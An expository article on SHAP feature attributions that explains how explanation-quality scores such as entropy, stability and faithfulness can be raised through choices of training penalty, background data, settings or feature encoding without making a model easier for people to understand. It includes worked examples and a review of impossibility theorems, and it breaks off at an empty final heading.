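# Gaming SHAP-based explanation scores: how a model can score well without being easier to understand

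## SHAP values and the scores computed from them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine learning model. It divides a prediction among the model's features, which are the pieces of information the model receives about a case, such as a loan applicant's income, age and number of missed payments. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is now the usual choice for models that work on tables of data in fields such as fraud detection, credit and healthcare.

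A model with 30 features yields 30 SHAP values for every prediction, too many to compare across models by eye. Researchers therefore condense them into an attribution score, a single number that they read as a measure of explanation quality. Some scores improve when a few features receive most of the attribution, others when explanations barely change from one case to the next. For example, Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, trained models to do well on scores of this kind and presented the better scores as better interpretability. Inferring interpretability from a score requires an assumption about what people find easier to understand, and that assumption differs between scores.

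### How to compute a SHAP value

SHAP uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Each member gets the amount by which the winnings rise when that member joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. SHAP treats the features as the team's members and the prediction as the winnings.

To apply this to a model, someone has to decide what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. The rule for that is the value function. Most models cannot run with blanks in their input, so SHAP software fills each blank with values from other cases and averages the outputs. The data that supply those values form the background distribution. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, write the value function as

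$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{F \setminus S})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is the subset with known values, and $X$ stands for values from the background distribution. Each filled-in case is a hybrid input that combines some of the applicant's values with somebody else's. If a hybrid has a 19-year-old's age and a 50-year-old's work history, the model has to make a prediction for a person who cannot exist. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a stricter rule, under which the blanks take only values that go with the known ones. That is hard to compute, so several of their practical methods simplify it by assuming that the features are independent of each other, which allows impossible hybrids.

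With the value function settled, the SHAP value of feature $i$ in a model with $d$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(|S|)\,\Delta_i(S), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set. $\Delta_i(S)$ is the change in the value function when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. The weight $w$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if all the features become known one at a time in random order, so it depends only on the size of $S$.

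Three properties make this division attractive:

- Efficiency: the SHAP values for a case add up to the gap between its prediction and the average prediction over the background.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the prediction among the features satisfies a closely related set of conditions. The proof takes the value function as given, so it does not determine which background data to use. None of the conditions concerns a person reading the result.

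We can work through the steps by hand for the model $f = 4a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. Let the background contain the four possible cases, all equally likely. Their outputs are 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the average is 3. The case to explain is (1,1), with an output of 6.

If only $a = 1$ is known, the output is 4 or 6, depending on $b$, and averages 5. If only $b = 1$ is known, the output is 2 or 6 and averages 4. So when $a$ comes first, it moves the expected output from 3 to 5, and when it comes second, it moves it from 4 to 6. Both steps add 2, so the SHAP value of $a$ is 2. For $b$, the steps are from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6, so its SHAP value is 1. The two values add up to 3, the gap between 6 and the average, as efficiency requires. Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut for linear models with independent features, which is to multiply each feature's weight by its distance from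 the mean. This gives the same values, 4 × 0.5 = 2 for $a$ and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for $b$.

SHAP values are harder to compute exactly for real models. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, which is more than a billion for 30 features. General-purpose software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the subsets, which introduces a little error.

SHAP is one of several explainers, which are procedures that assign each feature a number for its influence on a prediction. Another popular explainer, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of the complex model around one case. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared five explainers on models whose true feature contributions could be calculated exactly, including 2,000 synthetic models. SHAP was the most accurate, but all five became less accurate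 as the models gained features and interactions, which are effects that depend on several features jointly.

### Scores for concentration

SHAP entropy measures how evenly the credit is spread. Divide each absolute SHAP value by the total to get a share $p_j$, then compute

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j \ln p_j$$

In the worked example the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. The entropy would be 0 if one feature had all the credit, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln d$ when all $d$ features have equal shares. For two features the maximum is 0.69, so this explanation counts as nearly even although $a$ has twice the credit of $b$. Because the maximum grows with the number of features, a raw entropy means little without the feature count. Saadallah's datasets have between 4 and 30 features, so their maximums range from 1.39 to 3.40.

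Top-k concentration is the fraction of total absolute SHAP value that comes from the $k$ features with the largest absolute SHAP values. In the example, top-1 concentration is 2/3, or 0.67. Top-2 concentration is 1 for any two-feature model with at least one nonzero SHAP value, so the choice of $k$ matters a good deal. A third version, L1/L2 sparsity, divides the sum of the absolute SHAP values by the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, it is 3/√5, or 1.34. With two features, it ranges from 1 (all credit on one feature) to √2 (equal credit).

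Some papers link these scores to how easily people can understand an explanation. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses entropy to measure an explanation's complexity, on the grounds that people cannot process much information at once. By this measure, the simplest explanation puts everything on a single feature. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, and observes that the formulas in the literature measure various notions of an explanation's size.

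A small explanation can still be hard to understand. If the one dominant feature is a credit bureau's composite index, the entropy is close to 0, but the applicant still has no idea what went wrong. The scores also use absolute values, which discard whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, and 19 of them named that direction as a critical piece of information. A change in concentration may also barely affect what users see. The review tool that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built for fraud analysts shows bars for only the four largest SHAP values, however the rest of the credit is spread.

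### Scores for stability and agreement

A stability score measures how little attributions change from one input to another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, take the worst case among an input's neighbours:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

This score is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, and lower is better. The argument for it is that an explanation of one point should also roughly hold for nearby points. Subhash and colleagues argue similarly that a user who sees an explanation for one case assumes it applies to similar cases, and makes a mistake if it does not.

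Other papers compute stability differently, with very different results. In the worked example, suppose the neighbours of (1,1) are the cases that differ from it in one feature. Changing $a$ to 0 turns the SHAP values from (2, 1) into (−2, 1), a distance of 4. The formula of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides this by the distance between the inputs, which is 1, and gives 4. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide instead by the change in the model's output, which is 4, so the result is about 1. Bhatt and colleagues compare only neighbours with the same prediction. (1,1) has none, so its score is 0, the best possible. Subhash and colleagues found that, throughout the literature, the same term is used for several quantities and the same quantity goes by several terms.

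The stated aim of Saadallah's version is consistency across similar samples, but the formula adds up absolute differences in SHAP values over every pair of cases, similar or not. If all cases had identical SHAP values, those values would add up to the same total for each case, so by efficiency all cases would get the same prediction. A model can therefore get a perfect score on this penalty only if it predicts the same thing for every case.

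Even for the local version, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. An explanation that changes abruptly wherever the model does may be exactly right for someone debugging the model.

Agreement between explainers is the next family. Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. From these interviews the researchers derived six measures, which cover the features that two explainers pick out, their order and their signs. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the two top-k lists:

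$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If SHAP and LIME each list five features and share three, their feature agreement is 0.6. A high value reassures people, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both fit an additive model to the same kind of altered input, so they can make the same mistake.

### Scores for faithfulness

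Faithfulness scores test whether the features with the most credit really drive the output by removing them and checking how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such scores for image classifiers in *RISE*. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plot the model's probability for the predicted class. A good explanation makes the probability fall steeply, which leaves a small area under the curve. For the insertion score, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, and a large area indicates a good explanation.

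The same procedure works on $f = 4a + 2b$, using the output divided by 6 in place of a probability and replacing removed features with 0. Removing $a$ first takes the output from 6 to 2 to 0, and the area under the curve is 0.42. Removing $b$ first takes it from 6 to 4 to 0, for an area of 0.58. SHAP ranks $a$ before $b$, and that order gets the lower, better score, as it should.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions for two scores used with text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence with the highlighted words removed. Sufficiency is its confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text. Higher is better for both. Bhatt and colleagues instead reset random groups of features to a reference value and measure how well the drop in output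 correlates with each group's total credit.

The case for these scores is stronger than for concentration, because an explanation that misrepresents the model can lead its user to a wrong conclusion. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of whether an explanation matches the model. A classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a person who expects the explanation to point at the cow would give the correct explanation a low score.

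The weakness of these scores is that removing parts of an input can produce something unlike what the model was trained on, such as a photograph with holes in it or a review reduced to six words. The model's output may then not reflect how it treats ordinary inputs. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may report a balloon when an oval patch is revealed on a plain canvas. The two image scores also favour different explanations. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours methods that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread the credit more widely.

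### Tests with people and tests without

A computer can calculate all of the scores above without human involvement. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) places such measures at the last of three levels of evaluation.

1. Real users on real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation and recommend explanations written by humans as the baseline.
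2. Real users on simplified tasks, or human-grounded evaluation. Lay people might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. They might also just choose which of two explanations they find better.
3. Proxies without people, or functionally-grounded evaluation. A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation.

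Human utility is the measured benefit to people who use an explanation. Only tests at the first two levels can measure it, and some of those only record which of two explanations people prefer, not whether they understand the model well enough to predict its output correctly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formula a sensible proxy for experiments with people, which are slow, costly and sometimes unethical, once such experiments have validated it. For example, showing that a new method produces sparser models is useful evidence if somebody has already shown that sparser models help the people in question. Subhash and colleagues see a similar role for proxies, as a cheap filter before an expensive user study. For SHAP scores, the validation is doubtful because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no positive link between standard scores and how clear analysts found the explanations.

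### Gaming, with or without intent

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Low entropy might correlate with how understandable a model is, but that correlation can break once people start optimizing for low entropy.

Goodhart's law has exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites formal work in which the law holds or fails depending on how extreme values of the goal compare with extreme gaps between the goal and the measure. Optimizing a score can therefore also help people, so gaming here means raising an attribution score, on purpose or not, without raising human utility. If a company trains a model for low entropy and its loan officers then predict the model's decisions more accurately, the company has not gamed the score. If nobody tested the loan officers, the better score alone is not enough to tell whether the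 company gamed it.

There are four things to tune. One is the model. Saadallah adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss,

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{mean SHAP entropy} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{instability}$$

and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how hard training pushes on each score. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) also penalises explanations during training, and points out that this changes the learned model while the explanation method stays the same. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does the equivalent for agreement, making the amount of disagreement between explainers something that the developer can set.

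The explainer is just as adjustable, and adjusting it doesn't require changing the model. Bhatt and colleagues combine several explainers into one whose entropy is guaranteed to be no higher than that of any of the originals. Changing the background can have a larger effect. The three rows below all explain the same output of the same model, $f = 4a + 2b$ at (1,1).

| Background | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ | Top-1 concentration | Entropy | L1/L2 |
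|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases, equally likely | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| A single reference case, (0,1) | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only (0,0) and (1,1), equally likely, filling blanks with values that match the known feature | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.41 |

The second row has perfect concentration because the reference case has the same value of $b$ as the case being explained. The third has the worst possible concentration because $a$ and $b$ always match in that background, so either can be inferred from the other and SHAP splits the credit between them. Each row corresponds to a legitimate question about the model, and a developer who wants a tidy chart can pick the second. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that practitioners can adjust an explainer's settings until the explanations "look right".

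The score also depends on its settings, such as the $k$ in top-k, the size of a neighbourhood, and the value that replaces a deleted feature. In the deletion example above, filling with the average of 0.5 instead of 0 changes the area from 0.42 to 0.71, even though the model and SHAP values are the same. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred starting image for insertion partly because it exposes the classifier to fewer misleading edges, and they note that it gives higher scores for every method. They used it for all the methods they compared, which keeps the ranking fair, but their scores can't be meaningfully compared with scores that started from a grey canvas.

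Finally, a developer can choose among finished models. Many tasks allow a large number of models that have about the same accuracy but may use the features differently. These models are called a Rashomon set. A developer who trains fifty of them and keeps the one with the lowest entropy raises the score without changing a penalty, an explainer or a setting.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) repeats a list of four ways a measure can fail under Goodhart's law, and only one involves an adversary. In the others, the measure only approximates the goal, or it stops tracking the goal at extreme values, or changing it does not affect the goal because it never caused the goal. The developer with fifty models may sincerely believe that the tidiest chart belongs to the clearest model, and cannot find out whether it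 does unless somebody tests the people who have to use the model.

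## Why theory lets the score move while predictions stay the same

SHAP values depend partly on what a model outputs for hybrid inputs, which may never occur in real data. The model's measured accuracy depends only on its outputs for real cases. The SHAP values, and any attribution score computed from them, can therefore change while every real prediction stays the same, even in a model with only two features.

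### One set of predictions, many SHAP values

Suppose two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$, always have the same value in real data. For example, $a$ might record whether a loan applicant has a mortgage, and $b$ whether the applicant's credit file lists one. Half the applicants are (0,0) and half are (1,1). These two cases are the background distribution, and (1,1) is the case to explain.

The models $f = a$ and $h = ab$ both output 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1), so no test on real applicants can distinguish them. Each model's average output is 0.5, so by the efficiency property its SHAP values for (1,1) must add up to the remaining 0.5.

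If we know that $a = 1$, the output of $f$ is 1. If we know only that $b = 1$, the output still averages 0.5, because the software fills in $a$ from the background. So $a$ gets all the credit, and the SHAP values are (0.5, 0).

For $h$, if only $a = 1$ is known, the software fills in $b$ with 0 half of the time, so the output averages 0.5, as it did when nothing was known. The same happens if only $b$ is known. Whichever feature is revealed second adds the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25).

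SHAP entropy is therefore 0 for $f$ and 0.69 for $h$, the best and worst possible values for two features, even though both models make the same prediction for each real applicant.

The models differ only on the hybrid (1,0). In general, let $p$ be a model's output for (1,0) and $q$ its output for (0,1). Any model that outputs 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1) has the SHAP values

$$\phi_a = \frac{1 + p - q}{4}, \qquad \phi_b = \frac{1 - p + q}{4}$$

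The real predictions determine the sum of the SHAP values, but we can change how that sum is split between the features by changing the model's outputs for hybrids. For example, adding $c \cdot a(1-b)$ to $f$ shifts the SHAP values by $(0.25c, -0.25c)$. This changes no real prediction, because the added term is 0 for both kinds of real applicant and $c$ for the hybrid (1,0).

| Model | Output for (0,0) and (1,1) | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) | SHAP values | Entropy |
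|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| $ab$ | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 |
| $a + 2a(1-b)$ | 0 and 1 | 3 | 0 | (1, −0.5) | 0.64 |
| $a - 2a(1-b)$ | 0 and 1 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

The first and last models both have perfect entropy, although one chart shows all the credit going to $a$ and the other shows it going to $b$. A loan officer who knows that people with a mortgage get a 1 can predict all four models perfectly on real applicants, so the four are equal on that test of human utility.

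The training data contain neither (1,0) nor (0,1), so they don't constrain $p$ and $q$. The learning algorithm and its random starting point determine both, so nobody has to choose $c$ deliberately.

Real features seldom match perfectly, but a close match leaves nearly as much freedom. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, work through a case with three features that each average zero. The first two are both copies of one hidden quantity with a little noise added, and the third is unrelated. The models are

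$$f_\alpha = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal, changing $\alpha$ barely changes the predictions. The SHAP values are the three terms of the sum. When every feature equals 1, they are (1, 1, 1) at $\alpha = 0$ and (2, 0, 1) at $\alpha = 1$, and entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.64. Miroshnikov and colleagues also construct a model whose outputs shrink towards zero as the noise approaches zero, while its SHAP values grow without limit.

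### A repair that moves the problem

The obvious repair is to stop using hybrids. The literature calls the value function used so far marginal. The alternative is the conditional value function, which is the stricter rule from Lundberg and Lee's original definition:

$$ v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

It averages only over cases that share the known values.

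In the mortgage example, knowing either feature's value is now enough to determine that the output is 1, so SHAP gives the two features equal credit. The SHAP values are (0.25, 0.25) for all four models in the table and for any other model that gives the same outputs for real applicants.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any two models, the sum over features of the squared differences between their conditional SHAP values, averaged over the data, is never larger than the average squared difference between their predictions. With the conditional value function, a developer therefore cannot change the SHAP values much without also changing the predictions.

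The drawback is that $b$ gets half the credit for $f = a$, a model that ignores it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to explain, it received credit because it was correlated with the others. For linear models, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) states that a feature with a weight of zero always has a marginal SHAP value of zero, but its conditional value is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature is independent of the rest.

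Someone could also game the score by choosing which features to list. In the body mass index experiment, adding the unused feature to the list lowered the relative importance of the others. In the mortgage example, dropping $b$ from the list gives $a$ the whole 0.5, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.

Conditional averages are also hard to compute. With many features, few or no recorded cases share all the known values, so software has to estimate what such cases would look like. Miroshnikov and colleagues review several estimation methods and report that nobody has worked out their error bounds. The estimation method is one more setting a developer can adjust.

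### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which value function is right. Defenders of the marginal value function argue that it satisfies the dummy property, under which a feature the model never uses gets zero credit. Opponents object that it requires running the model on combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, argue that marginal and conditional values are useful for different questions. They call marginal values "true to the model" because they describe the formula that produces the output, and conditional values "true to the data" because they also reflect how the features are related in the world. They tested each kind on a task that should suit it.

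The first task used a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value and reset them to the average one at a time, starting from the top. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional one did. This makes sense, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use cannot change its output.

For the other task, they used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited relevant genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

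Both value functions can mislead someone with a causal question. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) describes a model that predicts lung cancer from a gene and chest pain and ignores smoking. If the gene also influences smoking, conditional SHAP values can credit smoking. If the model instead uses only smoking, marginal SHAP values give the gene no credit, even though it affects the prediction by making people more likely to smoke. Basu proposes a causal value function, which accounts for how setting one feature would change the others. This requires knowing what causes what, and it still produces some hybrids because, for example, changing an entry in someone's credit file does not give them a mortgage.

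Chen and colleagues conclude that most users want an explanation of the model itself, which favours marginal values. According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, people mainly use the marginal version, and it is built into the most popular SHAP software. The usual attribution scores therefore depend on hybrid inputs. Switching to conditional values would stop a developer from lowering entropy with hybrids, but entropy would then be the same for every model with the same predictions, so it could not separate $a$ from $ab$ or identify the clearest of those models.

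### When the freedom vanishes

This problem does not arise if every kind of hybrid has some chance of occurring in real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all real data must then have the same marginal SHAP values, because any difference on hybrids would also be a difference on real cases.

A small chance gives little protection, however. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ differ for 1% of applicants, half of them (1,0) and half (0,1). The models $a$ and $ab$ then disagree only on the (1,0) applicants, who make up 0.5% of the total. For a (1,1) applicant, the SHAP values are still (0.5, 0) for $a$ and about (0.25, 0.25) for $ab$. A developer could therefore move entropy from one end of its range to the other while losing at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

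Full protection requires independent features. When the features are independent, hybrids are exactly as common as the matching real cases, so the marginal and conditional SHAP values are equal and the bound on conditional values applies to both. Two models with nearly the same predictions must then have nearly the same SHAP values, on average over the data.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can still make different predictions. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of people correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them, and their SHAP values can then differ even when the features are independent.

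Features are rarely independent in tables about people, whose income, age and debts are correlated. Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and giving each group one value. In the mortgage example, the group of $a$ and $b$ has a value of 0.5 in all four models. If the groups are independent of each other, their marginal and conditional values are equal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a different argument. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

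### Redrawing the features

Even when inputs are perfectly independent, a developer can change the score by changing what counts as a feature. For example, suppose a credit model adds up ten independent inputs with equal weights, and an applicant is equally far above average on each. All ten SHAP values are equal, so entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If the data team adds up the inputs beforehand and gives the model the total as a single "financial strength index", the index receives all the attribution. Entropy then falls to 0 and top-1 concentration rises from 0.1 to 1.

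The model makes the same prediction as before for every combination of inputs, including combinations no real applicant could have. But the chart has shrunk from ten bars to one, so an applicant can no longer see how much a missed payment counted. Some composites help people. For example, a doctor may find body mass index easier to use than height and weight, because doctors already know what it means. But entropy is 0 for a familiar index, an obscure one and a clearly labelled group of features, so it can't be used to tell which of them a user would understand.

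Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used US census data to measure the effect of more ordinary choices. They kept the model fixed and changed only how they represented people's features. For one person in an income dataset, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth when they replaced exact ages with 12 equally wide bands. Elsewhere in their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

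An analyst could make any of these choices for good reasons. Hwang and colleagues report changes in rank and importance, not in attribution scores, but concentration scores use the same SHAP values, so they can change too. Entropy can also change with the number of columns. If a table stores smoking as two columns, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", an explanation may attribute part of the prediction to each, and the entropy depends on whether the analyst adds their SHAP values together first. Since 2020, researchers have also deliberately altered SHAP rankings in experiments to conceal a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

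### Averaging hides interactions

Models that make different predictions can also have the same SHAP values for an input, because a SHAP value averages a feature's effect over many situations. Let all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ be equally likely, so that hybrids cause no problems. One model outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ match and 0 if they don't. Another outputs their average, $(a+b)/2$. For the input (1,1), both models output 1 and have SHAP values of (0.25, 0.25), and both have an overall average output of 0.5.

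If $a$ and $b$ both change to 0, the matching model still outputs 1, while the averaging model drops to 0. Someone who sees only the explanation for (1,1) cannot tell which will happen.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain the loss with a formula that is equivalent to the usual definition:

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\tilde f_S(x_S)}{|S|}$$

Here $\tilde f_S$ is the part of the output that the features in $S$ produce jointly, beyond what smaller subsets account for. SHAP divides this part equally among the features in $S$. In the matching model, neither feature has any effect alone, but the pair has a joint effect of 0.5 at (1,1). Each feature gets half of it, so the SHAP values are the same as if each feature had a separate effect of 0.25.

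They prove that SHAP values can answer every question about a class of models if and only if those models have no interactions. They derive a practical check from this, which is to train an additive model (a sum of separate functions of each feature) on the same data as the complex model. SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy on that dataset if the additive model is as accurate as the complex one, but users should be wary if it is less accurate. In their experiments, the additive model was much less accurate at recognising bird species in photographs. They also note that additive models, sometimes with added pairs of features, do very well on many tabular datasets.

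When applied to ordinary SHAP software, the check can miss an interaction that changes SHAP values. Enouen and Liu study conditional values, for which $a$ and $ab$ are equivalent in the mortgage example. With marginal values, the interaction in $ab$ changes its SHAP values, but $ab$ still passes the check because the additive model $a$ is just as accurate.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts heart disease to show why interactions matter in practice. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients shows this value rising to about zero at age 53. A doctor reading the plot may conclude that the model would give the same patient a higher risk at an older age.

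That conclusion is safe for an additive model, because each SHAP value depends only on its own feature and the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with that feature. It can be wrong when features interact. A model might, for instance, treat chest pain during exercise as a risk only at certain ages. When age changes, the SHAP values of other features may then change too, and a plot for age leaves those changes out. The researchers found a patient whose predicted risk falls with age even though the plot for similar patients rises.

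The SHAP values for age in that plot looked stable across the patient's neighbours. A user can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong when the stability score is good.

The proposed remedy is an explanation card, which adds instructions and checks to the chart. For the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the software varies age while keeping everything else fixed, and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The card shows these as two lines around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the model's behaviour for similar patients if the lines are close together, but the card has a warning against this if they are far apart. The card works because running the model again provides information that the SHAP values lack.

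### What the impossibility results prove

Several theorems contain stronger claims about what SHAP values can't do. The best known is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns a user who sees a feature's attribution for one case and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near that case, such as whether raising the applicant's income raises or lowers the output.

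The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, which is another name for efficiency, and it must be linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions, every rule for choosing between the hypotheses satisfies

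$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates under each of the two hypotheses, measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, so the theorem means that no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

In a model with one feature, the SHAP value for a case is the model's output for that case minus its average output. Changing the outputs far from the case changes the average, so the SHAP value can take any size or sign while the model near the case stays the same. Income can therefore have a positive SHAP value whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as income increases. Unlike the mortgage example, this one doesn't need hybrids, but it does require changing the predictions for other people.

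Because the guarantee concerns the least favourable model, Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether the problem arises in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether SHAP values show which way to change a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better. The experiments used only neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about the tree-based models common in finance.

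They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. In one example, a user wants to know whether an output responds to small changes in ten features. Given a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

Enouen and Liu reply that such results are examples of failure that don't identify the common cause, which they take to be interactions between features. The one-feature example has no interactions, but it is consistent with their view because Bilodeau and colleagues give the user only a single SHAP value. Enouen and Liu treat a SHAP value as a function over all inputs, and for a model with one feature, the curve of this function reveals the model completely, up to a constant. A plot of many SHAP values can thus be informative where a single value is not, provided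 that interactions are weak.

Günther and colleagues make the role of prior knowledge explicit in their 2025 paper. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to one with lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this account, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

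SHAP values are provably uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. The result therefore depends on what the user already knows. A loan officer who is sure that the bank uses a simple model can learn something from an explanation from which a complete outsider would learn nothing.

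Another criticism comes from formal logic, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. SHAP can assign zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. Suppose again that all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, and that a model outputs 1 whenever $a = 1$. When $a = 0$, it outputs 4 if $b = 0$ and 0 if $b = 1$. At (1,1), $a$ alone guarantees the output, so $b$ is irrelevant. But the SHAP values are 0 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. Learning $a$ before $b$ lowers the expected output by 0.5, and learning it after $b$ raises it by 0.5, so its average contribution is 0. The explanation has an entropy of 0, which counts as perfect concentration, even though it gives all the attribution to the irrelevant feature.

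A user who reads a SHAP value of zero as "this feature made no difference" can be wrong, although defenders of SHAP have two fair replies to the example. The first is that SHAP is meant to divide up the gap between the prediction and the average, not to identify what guarantees a prediction, and $a$ contributes nothing to that gap on balance. The second is that the example depends on the numbers 4 and 0, which would be arbitrary if they were only labels for categories.

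The newest result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the mortgage example, the models $a$ and $b$ make the same predictions on real data, but a faithful ranking puts feature $a$ first for one model and feature $b$ first for the other. A ranking that is stable across equally good models has to be the same for both, so it can avoid the conflict only by declaring a tie, which makes it incomplete.

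These theorems limit what any concentration score can show, because such scores use only the attributions. If SHAP values don't determine how a model behaves near a case, their entropy doesn't either. Faithfulness scores run the model again and can detect more, but the masked inputs they use create other problems. The theorems don't address how people use explanations, and people may still make better decisions with an imperfect chart than with none.

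### How far optimisation can go wrong

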